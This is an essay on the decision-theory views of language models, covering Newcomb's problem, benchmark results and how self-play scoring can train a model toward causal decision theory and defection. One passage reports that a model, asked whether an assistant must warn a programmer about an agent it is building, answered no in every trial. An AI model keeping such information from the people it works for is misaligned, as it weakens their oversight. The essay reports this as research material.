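Training gives language models views about rational choice as well as about ethics. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of multiple-choice questions to measure these views. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version has 537 questions. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own opinion, for example on whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

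*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a question about whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she should, because if she can see the boxes, she will take both, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left her only $1,000. If she cannot see them, she will take one box and probably get the million.

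Models have become very good at such questions. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly. They leave the other 130 out of their index of reasoning ability. A model's ability to work out what each theory recommends doesn't show which theory is right.

When asked what they would choose in Newcomb's problem, models have mostly favoured taking one box. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that every model tested in 2025 favoured one-boxing, some for reasons like those behind FDT and others by appeal to EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the models of early 2026 would also smoke in the Smoking Lesion. It also cites a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that more capable models were more likely to take one box.

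FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but so does EDT if the tickle defence works. A model could also have learned the popular answer to each case separately. The models' agreement on one-boxing is not independent evidence for it, because they learned from human writing, including many arguments about this problem. More capable models favour one-boxing more, but training that makes them better at reasoning may also change their opinions in other ways.

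The opinion questions are also hard to interpret. In an example from Cooper, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer, Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four trials. This counts as the answer favourable to CDT, but it may only reflect a view about what an assistant has to report.

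Models' behaviour may be more informative. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models cooperated with copies of themselves, but just as much with a stranger whose choices were equally likely to match theirs. They therefore seem to respond to how likely the choices are to match, as EDT recommends, rather than to whether the other player is a copy. The models also differed a good deal from one another.

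Developers can change these tendencies without meaning to. Suppose they train a model on a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The developers run the game many times and score each attempt by how well it would do on average against the others. If 70% of the attempts cooperate, the scores are:

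Cooperate: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Defect: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4

Defecting scores exactly 1 point more than cooperating whatever the percentage is, so training that rewards above-average attempts makes the model defect increasingly often. It ends up with 0 points per game, although always cooperating would have earned it 1. The scoring compares each attempt with the others while holding their choices fixed, which is how causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act.

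In an experiment of this kind, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 learned to defect and became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the 130 opinion questions, 24 of its answers switched from favoring EDT to favoring CDT, and 2 switched the other way. The games were much simpler than the training companies normally use, so the effect there may be far weaker. Still, the change came from the choice of what to hold fixed when scoring the games, without anyone giving Kimi an argument for CDT or asking people for their verdicts about the twin Prisoner's Dilemma.
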